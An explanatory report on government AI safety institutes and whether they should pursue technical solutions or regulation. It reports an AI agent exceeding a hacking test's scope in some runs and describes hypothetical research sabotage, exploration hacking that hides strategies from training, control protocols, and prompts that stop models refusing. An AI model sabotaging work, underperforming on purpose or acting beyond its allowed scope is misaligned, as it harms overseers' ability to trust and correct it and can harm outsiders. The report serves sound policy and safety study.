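# Government and AI safety research: technical solutions or regulation

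## Government safety bodies and the instruments open to them

A government safety body is a public organisation that studies or tests for the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI), or funds research on them. It usually has no power to enforce rules. The UK set up the first in November 2023. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that ten other countries, including France and Japan, have since opened similar organisations, often with British help.

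These bodies work mainly on frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, from developers including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The models' generality matters for policy because nobody can list in advance everything that people will do with them. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), by the UK House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, points out that such a model can serve many purposes, whereas a conventional tool performs one task.

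The frontier also moves quickly, so a body that tests the leading models in spring has to test new ones by autumn. According to the UK's safety body, the AI Security Institute (AISI), two recent Chinese models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, perform about as well on tests of hacking skill as frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Both are open-weight models, so anyone can download and run them. By autumn, then, a model with close to the hacking ability of those tested in spring may be free to download.

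The underlying worry has hardly changed since 2023, when the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology wrote in *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* that "our ability to develop powerful systems outpaces our ability to make them safe". The department was concerned that people might use AI for disinformation, cyberattacks or chemical weapons, and it noted some experts' concern that humanity could lose control of advanced systems. The MPs' committee reached much the same judgement in November 2026.

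### Five instruments

To reduce these risks, a government can do or fund research, test models, write standards or regulate. In practice, these instruments differ in what happens when a developer ignores them.

| Instrument | Who acts | Whom it binds | If a developer ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doing research | Scientists on the public payroll | Nobody outside government | Nothing follows, and the method may go unused |
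| Funding research | A public grant-maker; universities, charities or firms do the work | The recipients, under the terms of the grant | Nothing follows for the developer |
| Testing models | A safety body, before release if the developer grants access | Nobody, unless a law or contract requires the test | The developer can withhold the model, or release it despite the findings |
| Writing standards | A standards agency, usually with industry | Nobody, until a law or contract adopts the standard | No penalty, though a customer may go elsewhere |
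| Regulating | A legislature, then a regulator or a court | Every developer within the law's scope | Fines, or orders to change, restrict or withdraw the model |

Research that a government does or funds works by producing something that developers want to use. One project in the AI Security Institute's *Our Research Agenda* collects requests about computer security, some harmful on balance and some harmless, to help developers decide what a model should refuse. The Institute also puts more than £15 million into grants for outside teams. The ministry originally planned to focus on work that academia and industry could not or would not do, which is the usual argument for spending public money on science. But developers do not have to use the resulting method if they find it slow or expensive.

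An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do or how it behaves. In one simple example, AISI staff and their government partners wrote requests for technical help with crimes, such as how to run an embezzlement scheme without alerting the auditors. They reworded and repeated the requests to make a larger set and put them to a variety of models. Another language model then graded each reply as substantial, unsubstantial or a refusal. A high share of substantial replies suggests that the model was poorly trained to refuse. AISI acknowledges that these tests cover only text and single exchanges. They also measure only whether the model complies, and a compliant answer might be of little use to a criminal who could have found the same information through an internet search.

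Without a law requiring access, a government can run such tests before release only if the developer hands over the model. After release, it can test whatever the public can use, and it can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. The US standards agency, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists assessments of several Chinese open-weight models, including GLM-5.2 and a DeepSeek model. The tests only produce findings. When the UK ministry set up its institute, it said the institute would not declare any system "safe" or be responsible for release decisions.

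A standard is an agreed written specification of good practice, voluntary unless a law or contract gives it force. NIST is drafting one on how to measure "uplift", the extra ability a person gains from an AI system's help, and is taking public comments until 22 February 2027. Developers can ignore the final document without legal penalty, but government purchasing can give them a commercial reason to follow it. NIST reports that its AI centre has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for US federal agencies, to support evaluation during procurement. A company that does badly in such an evaluation may lose a sale, even though no statute requires it to do well.

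Regulation means legal duties on developers or users of AI, enforced by penalties or orders. Of the five instruments, only regulation takes the choice away from the developer. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee observed that most of the advanced models come from firms headquartered in the United States and China, beyond the UK's jurisdiction. A country in that position can set conditions for selling in its market, but it will struggle to inspect a laboratory abroad. Developers abroad can still use safety methods that it publishes.

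### The UK's AI Security Institute

The UK's AI Safety Institute (AISI) grew out of the Frontier AI Taskforce, which the government launched in 2023. Ministers presented the institute to Parliament that November, the month the UK hosted the first international AI Safety Summit. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology gave it three functions: to evaluate advanced systems, drive foundational safety research, and pass information between governments, companies, academia and the public.

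The ministry wanted a public body for several reasons. Developers did their own safety research, but without a common standard of quality, and outsiders could not verify the results of tests inside the companies. The most persuasive reason was that only a state can do some evaluations, because judging whether a model gives dangerous help with a weapon requires classified information.

A sentence in the same founding paper still defines AISI's legal position: "The Institute is not a regulator and will not determine government regulation." Under the original plan, AISI would first build understanding, and its findings would then inform the UK's regulatory framework. Three years on, the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found that the UK still had no legislative framework for frontier AI.

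On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, renamed the body the AI Security Institute in a speech at the Munich Security Conference. The UK government's announcement, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, tied the new name to risks such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and added a criminal misuse team to work with the Home Office. Kyle said that the institute's work would not change, but the announcement also ruled out a focus on bias or freedom of speech. This is hard to reconcile with his statement, because the 2023 paper had listed biased outputs and discrimination among the early priorities for testing. Most of the remaining programme survived, including research on keeping AI systems under human control.

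AISI today is a directorate, a division of a ministry. Its website describes it as a research organisation within the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. Ministers created and renamed it without an act of Parliament, and Parliament has given it no power over companies. Cavanaugh and Camilleri stress that it cannot compel a developer to share a model and relies on the laboratories' goodwill, an arrangement they describe as under threat.

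### The US centre and its three names

The American counterpart began as the US AI Safety Institute and has changed its name twice without gaining any authority over developers. The U.S. Department of Commerce announced it in *Department of Commerce to Establish U.S. Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2023), released during the British summit and in the same week as an executive order on AI by President Biden. The department placed the institute within NIST, which has long developed technical standards. The institute was to help develop standards for the safety, security and testing of models, work on ways to authenticate AI-generated content, and provide environments where researchers could evaluate new risks.

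In June 2025, under President Trump, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick turned the U.S. AI Safety Institute into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of "censorship and regulations" under the guise of national security. He had spoken more bluntly about the government's role in checking models at an awards ceremony a few days earlier, saying "we're not going to regulate it", according to ETCentric's *Safety Institute Is Now Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, which quoted the trade publication Deadline.

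The centre's role changed along with its name. CAISI became industry's main point of contact in government for testing. Its own evaluations were to concentrate on "demonstrable risks, such as cybersecurity, biosecurity, and chemical weapons", and it was to examine adversary countries' AI systems for hidden vulnerabilities and foreign influence. It was also to represent US interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology, a task with no parallel in AISI's founding paper. A government safety body can therefore be used to oppose regulation abroad as well as to substitute for it at home.

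The centre got its third name in autumn 2026. On 29 September Trump signed an order replacing "Artificial Intelligence" with "Super Intelligence" as the official term, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026). By 12 October Reuters, in *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), was calling the centre the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The new name does not seem to have changed what the centre studies. The order borrows its definition of super intelligence from the existing statutory definition of artificial intelligence, as Giella (2026) explained in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies*. NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* lists nearly the same tasks as in 2025, with "SI" in place of "AI". Both the standards and the agreements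 under which developers submit models for testing are still voluntary.

The centre has also had no basis in statute. In June 2026 the House science committee voted unanimously for a bill that would establish it in law and give it a fourth name, the Center for AI Security and Innovation, as Roll Call reported in *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). Meanwhile, the executive branch can reorganise it at will. According to former officials in *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story published by ABC News, the centre's officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office.

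### How a regulator differs

The other national bodies mostly follow the British and American pattern. In May 2024, as a summit opened in Seoul, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *U.S. Secretary of Commerce Gina Raimondo Releases Strategic Vision on AI Safety* set out a plan for a global network of AI safety institutes, which first met in San Francisco later that year. The network now publishes shared practices as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science, having dropped "safety" from its name as the British and American institutes did. Members can agree on measurement most easily, and it commits none of them to making rules.

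The European Union's AI Office, part of the European Commission, oversees the duties that the AI Act of 2024 places on developers of general-purpose models. The Commission can demand documents, evaluate models itself, and order developers to restrict or withdraw them. Since August 2026 it has also been able to fine a developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company risks a fine if it refuses a formal Commission request for information or access, whereas refusing AISI access breaks no law.

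The two kinds of organisation may do quite similar work from day to day. The AI Office, for example, employs technical specialists and has helped to produce a voluntary code of practice. One organisation can also both test products and make rules. ABC News carried a comparison with American car safety, where a single federal agency crashes cars with dummies inside, analyses and publishes the data, and then prescribes national safety standards. An organisation is a regulator if it has the legal power to make an unwilling company act.

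UK regulators deal with AI within their own fields. The Institute for Government's *Artificial intelligence* describes cooperation between the authorities for financial conduct, data protection, competition and communications. None of them regulates frontier models as such. The House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee listed ten gaps in the country's framework, several of which were missing powers that a frontier regulator would normally hold: a right of access to models, compulsory incident reporting, and authority to restrict or halt deployment.

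A government with a research body but no such regulator has to decide whether to prioritise technical solutions, meaning methods that make an AI system or its use safer, and wait until those methods exist before imposing legal duties. It also has to consider whether public research and agreed standards can keep pace with companies that advance the state of the art every few months.

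## What counts as a technical solution

Much of the work of government safety bodies is measuring dangers, which does not count as a technical solution because it does not make an AI system or its use safer.

### Measuring a risk, reducing it and showing the result

The AI Security Institute's research on agents illustrates the difference. An agent is a model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a web browser. The institute published AgentHarm, a set of harmful tasks for agents, and found that leading models attempted surprisingly many of them even when nobody had tried to trick them. A simple reusable prompt could also stop the models from refusing without making them less competent. Developers could use these results to retrain a model or filter its inputs, but the results alone did not reduce the risk.

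Showing that a risk has fallen is harder still. A developer can add a filter and run the test again, and a better score is evidence that the filter works on those tasks. It is weak evidence about requests that nobody thought to include, or about whether the filter is running everywhere it should be. A developer can therefore overestimate its protection, as Anthropic did. In August 2026 the company disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters it uses against chemical and biological misuse. It had not noticed the gap earlier, according to a blog post on the disclosure, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

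Engineers in other dangerous industries deal with this problem by writing a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For advanced AI, the argument can take several forms, which *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) places in a rough order as models improve. A developer can argue that the system is unable to cause the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it would not try. An inability argument needs only a convincing test, not a technical solution, but it expires when the developer trains a more capable model.

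AISI uses the word "solutions" more broadly. Its research agenda separates work on risks from work on solutions, but the solutions section includes writing safety cases and attacking existing safeguards to test them. Both are useful, but they make a system safer only once a developer acts on the results.

### Safeguards, control and alignment

In March 2025, UK AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* warned that this gap "is growing fast". After spending the previous year building tests, the institute planned to do and fund more research on mitigations, and was hiring for three teams. It gave no figure for the gap, and it is not obvious how to calculate one, since a model's score on a hacking test and the strength of a filter have no common unit.

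The safeguards team deals with people who misuse AI. A company that runs a model on its own computers can protect it in layers: training it to refuse, monitoring conversations as they happen, reserving the most capable version for vetted users, and quickly fixing newly found weaknesses. The team also studies attacks by outsiders on a well-meaning user's system, such as instructions hidden in a web page that an agent reads. Open-weight models are the most difficult case, because UK AISI considers most of the layers largely infeasible for them and users can retrain them until they stop refusing. A government that relies on safeguards therefore has to consider how soon models with few safeguards will have similar abilities.

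The control team assumes that a model might work against the people running it. It looks for combinations of monitoring, restricted access and human checking that would still prevent serious harm, and tests them by having a team play the hostile system. It focuses on AI that developers use inside their own companies, where a model may have access to sensitive code. AISI does not expect these methods to be enough indefinitely, because at some level of capability the human checkers can no longer follow what they are checking.

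Alignment research aims to make AI systems pursue what their developers and users intend, so that they do not attempt harm in the first place. One of its main problems is scalable oversight. Developers train models partly by rewarding good answers, which becomes unreliable when people cannot tell whether an answer is good. Even if training brings a model's error rate down to a low level, the remaining errors could follow a pattern that defeats human intentions. Researchers would like to find such patterns through interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. When UK AISI's alignment team described its plans in May 2025, it wrote that "no known technical mitigations are reliable past AGI", meaning artificial general intelligence, or AI with roughly human-level ability across most tasks.

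### From a safety case to a research question

The alignment team chooses its research by writing safety cases for systems that do not exist yet. It thinks alignment researchers tend to pick problems that are theoretically attractive or easy to test, and so neglect more important ones. To avoid this, it takes a promising method and sketches the whole argument a developer would need to make for it. It then looks for unsupported steps, restates each as a problem that specialists in an existing field would recognise, and pays some of them to work on it. Many of these specialists have never worked on AI safety.

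The team's most detailed sketch concerns a company that uses a slightly superhuman AI agent for its own AI research. The agent might sabotage the research, for example by reporting false experimental results. It therefore works in an offline data centre and does one or two weeks of human work in a fixed period, perhaps 12 hours. It then sends back something like a research paper, and the company resets the data centre.

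The company trains this agent through debate. One copy of the model, the prover, breaks its answer into smaller claims. Another copy, the estimator, assigns each claim a probability of being true. Human judges, or a model that imitates them, rule only on the small claims left at the end, and these rulings determine each copy's reward. A judge who cannot assess the whole answer may still be able to assess one small part. The hope is that honesty is the winning strategy under the right scoring rules.

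Buhl and colleagues divide the argument for safety into four claims.

| What the developer must show | Proposed support | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training has taught the system to play the debate game well | Further training brings little improvement, and the outputs look reasonable | The system may have avoided some winning strategies |
| A system that plays well gives mostly correct answers | A mathematical proof about the game, and trial debates with human judges | Judges may make systematic errors, and some false arguments are too complex to refute |
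| The system behaves similarly once in use | Training continues during use | Continued training comes too late if a single error can do great harm |
| The setting can tolerate the remaining errors | The data centre is offline and regularly reset | The argument assumes a system that is not extremely superhuman |

The first claim shows how the method turns a general worry into a research question. Formally, playing well means that training has reached an approximate global equilibrium, in which neither debater could do much better by changing its policy. The developer can observe that the rewards have levelled off, but they would also level off if the model had never tried some highly rewarded strategies. For instance, it might have avoided a good counterargument to keep it hidden from people, so that training never reinforced it. Researchers call this exploration hacking. Buhl and colleagues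 have no reliable way to rule it out and call this "a major gap" in their sketch.

They can at least say precisely what is missing. Researchers need to find out whether the model is giving up reward that it could have earned, which doesn't require defining a scheming AI or deciding whether a particular model is one. The paper lists several ways to investigate. One is to freeze the prover and keep training the estimator against it. If the prover is already playing its best strategy, this extra training should not reduce the prover's reward much. A large fall would suggest that the prover had left better strategies unexplored. Another is to sample many answers from a model that researchers trust and keep the best, which gives a rough idea of how much a system could gain by exploring further.

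There is also a theoretical version, which belongs to learning theory, the branch of mathematics and computer science that studies when a training process gets close to the best possible result. According to AISI's alignment team, the existing guarantees require a property called convexity, which neural networks lack. So a mathematician could ask under what conditions a neural network trained by reward comes close to the optimum, and how one might tell from its internal structure that it has not. AISI has since made learning theory one of the research areas of the Alignment Project, its grant programme. UK AISI's *Our priority research areas* sets out the whole programme as questions grouped by discipline, so that applicants can go directly to their own.

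The fourth claim depends on a mathematical bound. Suppose that each decision can cause a loss of at most ρ, that the company retrains the system after every k decisions, and that the system makes T decisions in all. With a perfect training objective, the total loss compared with an aligned system then grows at most in proportion to ρk√T. Since √T grows more slowly than T, the average loss per decision shrinks over time. This is reassuring only when ρk is small relative to what is at stake. The alignment team also warns that an error rate of one in a thousand may be tolerable when the errors are random, but a capable system might choose which answers to get wrong.

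Buhl and colleagues do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety argument on this basis. The experimental results are also mixed. Debate has helped judges reach the right answer when the debaters had information the judges lacked, but it has not helped in experiments where that advantage was small or absent. Still, several of the subproblems would matter even if debate failed. One reader of the team's agenda did not expect debate to work but thought they would be broadly useful.

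*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) makes a more basic criticism, that alignment researchers mostly use safety cases to justify a finished system at deployment. In established industries, engineers use them throughout a system's life to decide how to reduce hazards. The criticism applies more to a company defending a release than to AISI's sketches, which are written years ahead to find out what is missing. But a sketch built around one method can also miss hazards that a wider analysis would find.

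### Two other research programmes

AISI's priorities are fairly close to those of the wider field. The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities, which researchers from several countries drew up after a conference in April 2025, divides the field into assessing risks, developing trustworthy systems, and monitoring and intervening after deployment. AISI works on all three. But the Consensus gives assessment the same standing as the other two research areas, while AISI classes most of it as work on risks, separate from solutions. The Consensus also uses "control" more broadly than AISI does, to include tracking AI across the economy and preparing society for failures.

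Safeguarded AI, a programme of Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), began with a more ambitious idea of proof. In ARIA's 2024 design, experts would write a mathematical model of the setting where an AI system was to work, such as an electricity grid, and specify precisely which outcomes were acceptable. The AI would then have to prove that its proposed action kept the risk below a stated limit, and a separate program could check the proof. The solution would therefore produce its own evidence of safety, at least if the model of the setting was accurate. AISI's alignment team doubts that full formal verification is realistic, but it also thinks that experiments on today's models may be too weak. It looks for an approach in which a proof covers what training would achieve with enough resources, and experiments test whether the training achieved this.

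### Where technical work and regulation overlap

The distinction between technical solutions and regulation is less clear when a law refers to a technology. Suppose a law requires every company hosting a model to monitor it for misuse. The monitor is a technical solution, and the duty to run it is regulation. A government that wants effective monitoring everywhere needs both, because a law cannot make a poor monitor work and companies may decline to install a good one if they are not required to.

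A threshold in a statute is a less obvious case. Several governments have used 10^26 training calculations as the point at which extra duties apply to a model. The number comes from a measurement, but writing it into law determines who must comply and does not make any model safer. Critics have called the figure rather arbitrary because it is used as a proxy for danger but does not measure it.

A threshold based on what a model can do would be closer to the actual concern but harder to apply. Anthropic has an early warning threshold of this kind for AI that automates AI research. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined the company's evidence with extensive access to non-public data. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but considered it plausible that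 those models had already crossed the threshold. If a legal duty had depended on the answer, the two organisations would have disagreed about whether the law applied. Anthropic had also revised its threshold since its previous report, and a company can make such a change much faster than a legislature can.

Other technical work is meant to make rules enforceable. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) defines technical AI governance as technical analysis and tools that support the effective governance of AI. Such work can show where a rule is needed, help officials choose between rules, or provide a way to enforce one. The paper covers ways to let an auditor examine a model without receiving a copy that could be stolen, to verify where advanced chips are, and to check a developer's account of its training data.

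Reuel and colleagues distinguish technical AI governance from AI safety research because it does not aim directly to make AI systems safer. By the same reasoning, a device that verifies a chip's location is not a technical solution in itself, but a way to make a possible law workable. A few items fit both descriptions. For example, a model that resists attempts to remove its safeguards would reduce misuse without any law, and a regulator could also require that resistance.

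A government can therefore fund technical research without choosing technical solutions over regulation. Some of that research is needed to regulate well. Officials in several countries have proposed watermarks, hidden signals that identify AI-generated content, but Reuel and colleagues found it unclear whether current methods would achieve what the officials wanted. Reuel and colleagues also caution against relying on technical fixes for social problems, and note that hardware built to monitor AI developers could let a state spy on people who use the same chips legitimately.

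### Whether a model can be safe by itself

The computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) object to the assumption behind much of this research. In *AI safety is not a model property*, they argue that whether a use of AI is safe usually depends on context that the model lacks. A phishing email, for example, may say only that a deadline is near and ask the reader to click a link. The harm lies in the linked web page, which the model is never shown. A model that refused to write all such emails would also have to refuse ordinary ones, including legitimate marketing. Disinformation raises the same problem, because a propagandist can ask for an accurate summary of the news and add the misleading context separately.

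If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, most of the best defences against misuse are outside the model. Email scanners and lists of malicious websites work against phishing whether a person or a machine wrote the message. Companies that host models can review an account's whole history, which reveals much more about a user's purpose than a single request does. Narayanan and Kapoor would still have experts attack models before release, as an early warning of what criminals may soon be able to do, but they would not expect this to certify any model as safe.

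Their objection is mainly about misuse, and they say it applies less strongly to other failures. They also accept some exceptions, including sexual images of children, which are harmful whatever the user intends. The essay first listed intimate images made without consent as another exception, but they corrected it after a reader pointed out that a model cannot know whether the person consented. They added that refusing to generate any nude images was still a worthwhile trade-off for many developers. So a model can reduce harm without knowing the context if users lose little when it refuses innocent requests, as with nude images, but they would lose a great deal if it refused to write emails.

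In reply, *AI Safety is Sometimes a Model Property* (Cullen, 2024) argues similarly that some interventions belong in the model and others in the surrounding system or the place where people use it, and that a blanket rule against either is unhelpful. Safety engineers outside AI have traditionally assessed a system in its context of use, so the safety case for a self-driving car depends on road layouts, speed limits and weather. *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety* (McDermid, Jia and Habli, 2025) calls this "downstream" safety and contrasts it with "upstream" work on frontier models, which considers dangers before anyone has chosen an application.

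The spread of agents has also weakened the original objection somewhat. An agent that runs a whole phishing campaign handles the fraudulent web page as well as the email, so it has much more of the context it would need to refuse. A careful criminal could still divide the work between several models.

With agents, the concern is often what the system does on its own initiative. In a 2026 AISI test of hacking skill, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that in 9 of 43 runs the model went beyond the intended scope of the test in ways that affected real people and organisations. The test setup mattered, because AISI had deliberately given the model internet access, which was its normal practice then but no longer is, and the safeguards on Anthropic's general-release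 models were switched off. The model's own tendencies mattered too, since it stayed within bounds in the other 34 runs under the same general arrangements. Cutting off internet access protects outsiders during a test, but it is not much help to a customer whose agent needs the internet to do its job.

### How well present methods work

The best recent evidence on alignment and control comes from Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), which argues that the company's own models are safe enough. Its section on misalignment is organised much like a safety case. It begins with a claim about inability, that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. It also claims that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that the company's monitoring and security would probably prevent a catastrophe if some misalignment had gone unnoticed. The report concludes that the overall risk is low.

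METR staff reviewed that section in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) said their best guess was that Anthropic was right, but they attributed the low risk mainly to the models' limited capabilities, and less to safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would have detected a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose.

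The review was fairly brief, and the reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication, although it removed nothing and the reviewers say they did not change their conclusions. If the veto had any effect, it probably made the review kinder, so the criticisms deserve some weight.

If the reviewers are right, the main reason for confidence in summer 2026 was an inability argument, which will stop holding as models improve. Anthropic's own risk ratings have moved in the expected direction. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) records that Anthropic judged the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 models to be very low but not negligible. In August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". These ratings cover slightly different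 risks, so they do not measure a trend precisely, but they are not evidence that safety methods are improving faster than the models.

Measurement is also getting harder. Anthropic's best task-based tests of whether AI can automate research have saturated, meaning that models now score too near the top to be told apart. METR therefore had to rely on other evidence from inside the company when it assessed how much AI was speeding up research there. Much of that evidence could be interpreted in several ways, and Anthropic's own researchers were also very unsure how to combine it.

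Outsiders can check little of this for themselves. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic let METR publish its overall conclusions about risk but redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this because the information could help other developers advance faster. If that is true, as it may well be, a developer can have good reason to keep secret the facts needed to show that its frontier model is safe.

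## Why a safety body might put technical solutions first

Five premises make up the case for a government safety body to concentrate on technical solutions:

1. Rules can only require what someone knows how to do, and nobody has a method that works reliably for systems much stronger than today's.
2. Companies invest too little in safety research because the knowledge it produces is a public good: many people can use it at once, and it is hard to stop anyone from using it.
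3. A body with scientists and secure access, but no enforcement powers, adds most through research.
4. Safety methods cross borders and laws do not.
5. Research meets less political resistance than regulation.

"Putting research first" can mean that a safety body spends most of its own staff time and money on research while legislators make rules, or that a government holds back its rules until the research has produced something worth requiring. Only premise 1 gives a direct reason to delay rules, and only for some kinds of rule. Premise 4 gives a country like the UK some reason to rank research above legislation. The other premises are good reasons to do research, but a government can act on them and regulate at the same time.

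### Premise 1: rules need a known method

A law can prescribe a safety method only if the method exists. UK AISI acknowledged in 2025 that nobody could guarantee that highly capable systems would act as people intend, and that safeguards against misuse were not designed to withstand a model that deliberately works around them. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, who previously led safety teams at OpenAI and DeepMind, writes in *Why I joined AISI* that every existing approach still has conceptual or experimental milestones to reach before anyone can confidently rely on it. He adds that researchers have known about many of these problems for years but have made slow progress.

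If Parliament wrote one of these methods into law today, companies would have to adopt a method with known gaps. They could then cite their compliance as evidence of safety.

But many rules don't prescribe a method. A law can require a developer to report incidents, give inspectors access, or withhold a model that fails a test, and companies already know how to do all of this. A legislature can also pass a technology-forcing rule, which requires a result and leaves industry to find the means. Premise 1 is therefore a strong argument against a detailed engineering code for alignment, but a weak one against most other regulation.

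A defender of the premise could reply that some of these rules would amount to a ban. If developers had to prove that a much stronger system was safe before releasing it, and nobody knew how, they could not release it. That is true, but they could still follow the rule by holding the system back. Whether the rule justifies losing the system's benefits depends on how dangerous the system would be.

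Irving draws a different lesson from the slow progress. He expects good solutions to be available "given sufficient time", and thinks governments have a key role in helping developers coordinate on safer choices, because market pressure pushes developers towards speed. If safety research lacks time, slow progress is a reason to slow development as well as to fund more research.

### Premise 2: companies invest too little in safety knowledge

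The economic argument comes from Richard Nelson's "The Simple Economics of Basic Scientific Research", published in 1959, and a 1962 paper by Kenneth Arrow, his colleague at the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. Both papers start from the gap between the private and social value of research. A company decides whether to fund research by comparing the cost with what it will earn, but society also gains from what everyone else can do with the result. Where that extra gain is large, companies will turn down projects that would be worth doing for society as a whole.

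In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) gave three reasons to expect too little research. The first is risk. Nobody can predict what research will find, and an insurer that paid out for failed projects would weaken the incentive to succeed.

Knowledge is also hard to sell. Buyers cannot judge what information is worth without seeing it, and once they have seen it, they have it for free. Patents help only partly, because using an idea tends to reveal it and staff take what they know to their next employer.

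Arrow's last reason is that knowledge costs almost nothing to share once it exists. The most efficient price would therefore be zero, but at that price nobody has a commercial reason to produce it. All three problems are worse for basic research, which is useful mainly for further research. Arrow concluded that governments, or other bodies that do not need to make a profit, would have to finance some of this research.

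The argument concerns how much safety research AI companies do, so the fact that they publish some does not refute it. The National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999) says that one cannot answer the question "Will there be enough?" by saying that there will be some.

Suppose a company discovers a reliable way to tell when a model is hiding its abilities during training. Publishing the method would benefit everyone by making rivals' models safer, but the company would earn nothing from that. If it keeps the method secret, it may gain an advantage over rivals whose models remain dangerous. In both cases, the company's profits are a poor measure of the discovery's value.

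The economic reasoning that supports public research also supports regulation. Most victims of an AI catastrophe would be neither shareholders nor customers of the company that caused it, so the company would not bear the full cost. Economists usually recommend taxes, liability or regulation for that kind of problem. A research grant makes safety methods cheaper to adopt, but it doesn't make the company pay for the danger it creates for other people.

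An industry can underinvest in some kinds of research even when it spends as heavily on research as AI does. The National Research Council discusses several ways in which companies can spend too much, and one of them, racing, fits AI well. Being first to market may be worth a great deal to a company even if customers gain little from getting the product a few months sooner, so companies duplicate each other's work and spend extra to finish sooner. But racing also leads them to neglect research that does not help them win. The council judged that underinvestment was still more likely overall, and concluded that governments should give more attention to which research they fund.

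Governments can choose badly too. Arrow cited work by his RAND colleague Charles Hitch, who thought that public funders were biased against risky projects and made decisions too centrally. Arrow also recommended backing a wide variety of approaches early, when nobody knows which will succeed, and dropping the less promising ones as evidence comes in. AISI's practice of funding specialists from many disciplines fits this advice.

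### How much would be worth spending

The economist Charles Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, starts from a number that US agencies already use. When they judge whether a safety measure is worth its cost, they value a life at around $10 million. Removing a 1% risk of death is therefore worth

1% × $10 million = $100,000

to each person. Average output per person in the United States is about $85,000 a year, so this is more than a full year's income. It is a one-off sum for protection against a one-off danger. Spread over 20 years, it comes to $5,000 a year, or about 6% of average income.

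This would be the right amount only if the money removed the whole risk. Jones therefore builds a model in which people choose between consuming their income and spending some of it to make extinction less likely. At the best level of spending, the ratio of safety spending to consumption equals the product of three numbers:

- how responsive the risk is to spending, with 0.01 meaning that 1% more spending lowers the risk by 0.01% of its level
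- the size of the risk
- the value of a person's remaining life, measured in years of consumption

With values that Jones considers cautious, this gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

His full baseline is less cautious. It assumes a 1% risk that arrives in ten years, half of which no spending can remove. Spending a year's gross domestic product (GDP) would eliminate half of the rest. The model gives no weight to future generations. On these assumptions, the best budget is 15.8% of GDP every year, which would lower the risk from 1% to 0.67%. Varying one assumption at a time changes the best budget considerably.

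| Assumption changed | Baseline | New value | Best spending, % of GDP a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 15.8 |
| Risk of extinction | 1% | 0.5% | 8.3 |
| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 20% | 5.9 |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would eliminate | 50% | 20% | 7.2 |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5 million | 8.3 |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 20 | 10.2 |
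| Weight on future people | None | One generation the size of today's population | 29.5 |

The best budget can also be zero. The first dollar is worth spending only if it buys more than a dollar's worth of reduced risk. Jones estimates this return by multiplying three baseline figures: the share of the removable risk that spending a year's GDP would eliminate (half), the number of years available (ten), and the value of removing that risk (0.6 of a year's GDP). The result is 3, so the first dollar buys about three dollars' worth of reduced risk. If spending were one-fifth as effective, the result would be 0.6, and the best budget in the model would be zero.

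Jones ran 10 million simulations with assumptions drawn from wide ranges. The best budget averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs, but it was zero in 33%. He chose the effectiveness ranges himself, since nobody has measured how much risk a billion dollars of safety research removes.

This creates some tension with premise 1. The further researchers are from a reliable method, the less certain it is that money will produce one, and how effective the spending is is one of the assumptions that can reduce Jones's answer to zero. A supporter of public research has to believe both that the problem is unsolved and that money would help to solve it. It is reasonable to believe both, as people often do in medicine, but the size of the danger alone does not show that money would help.

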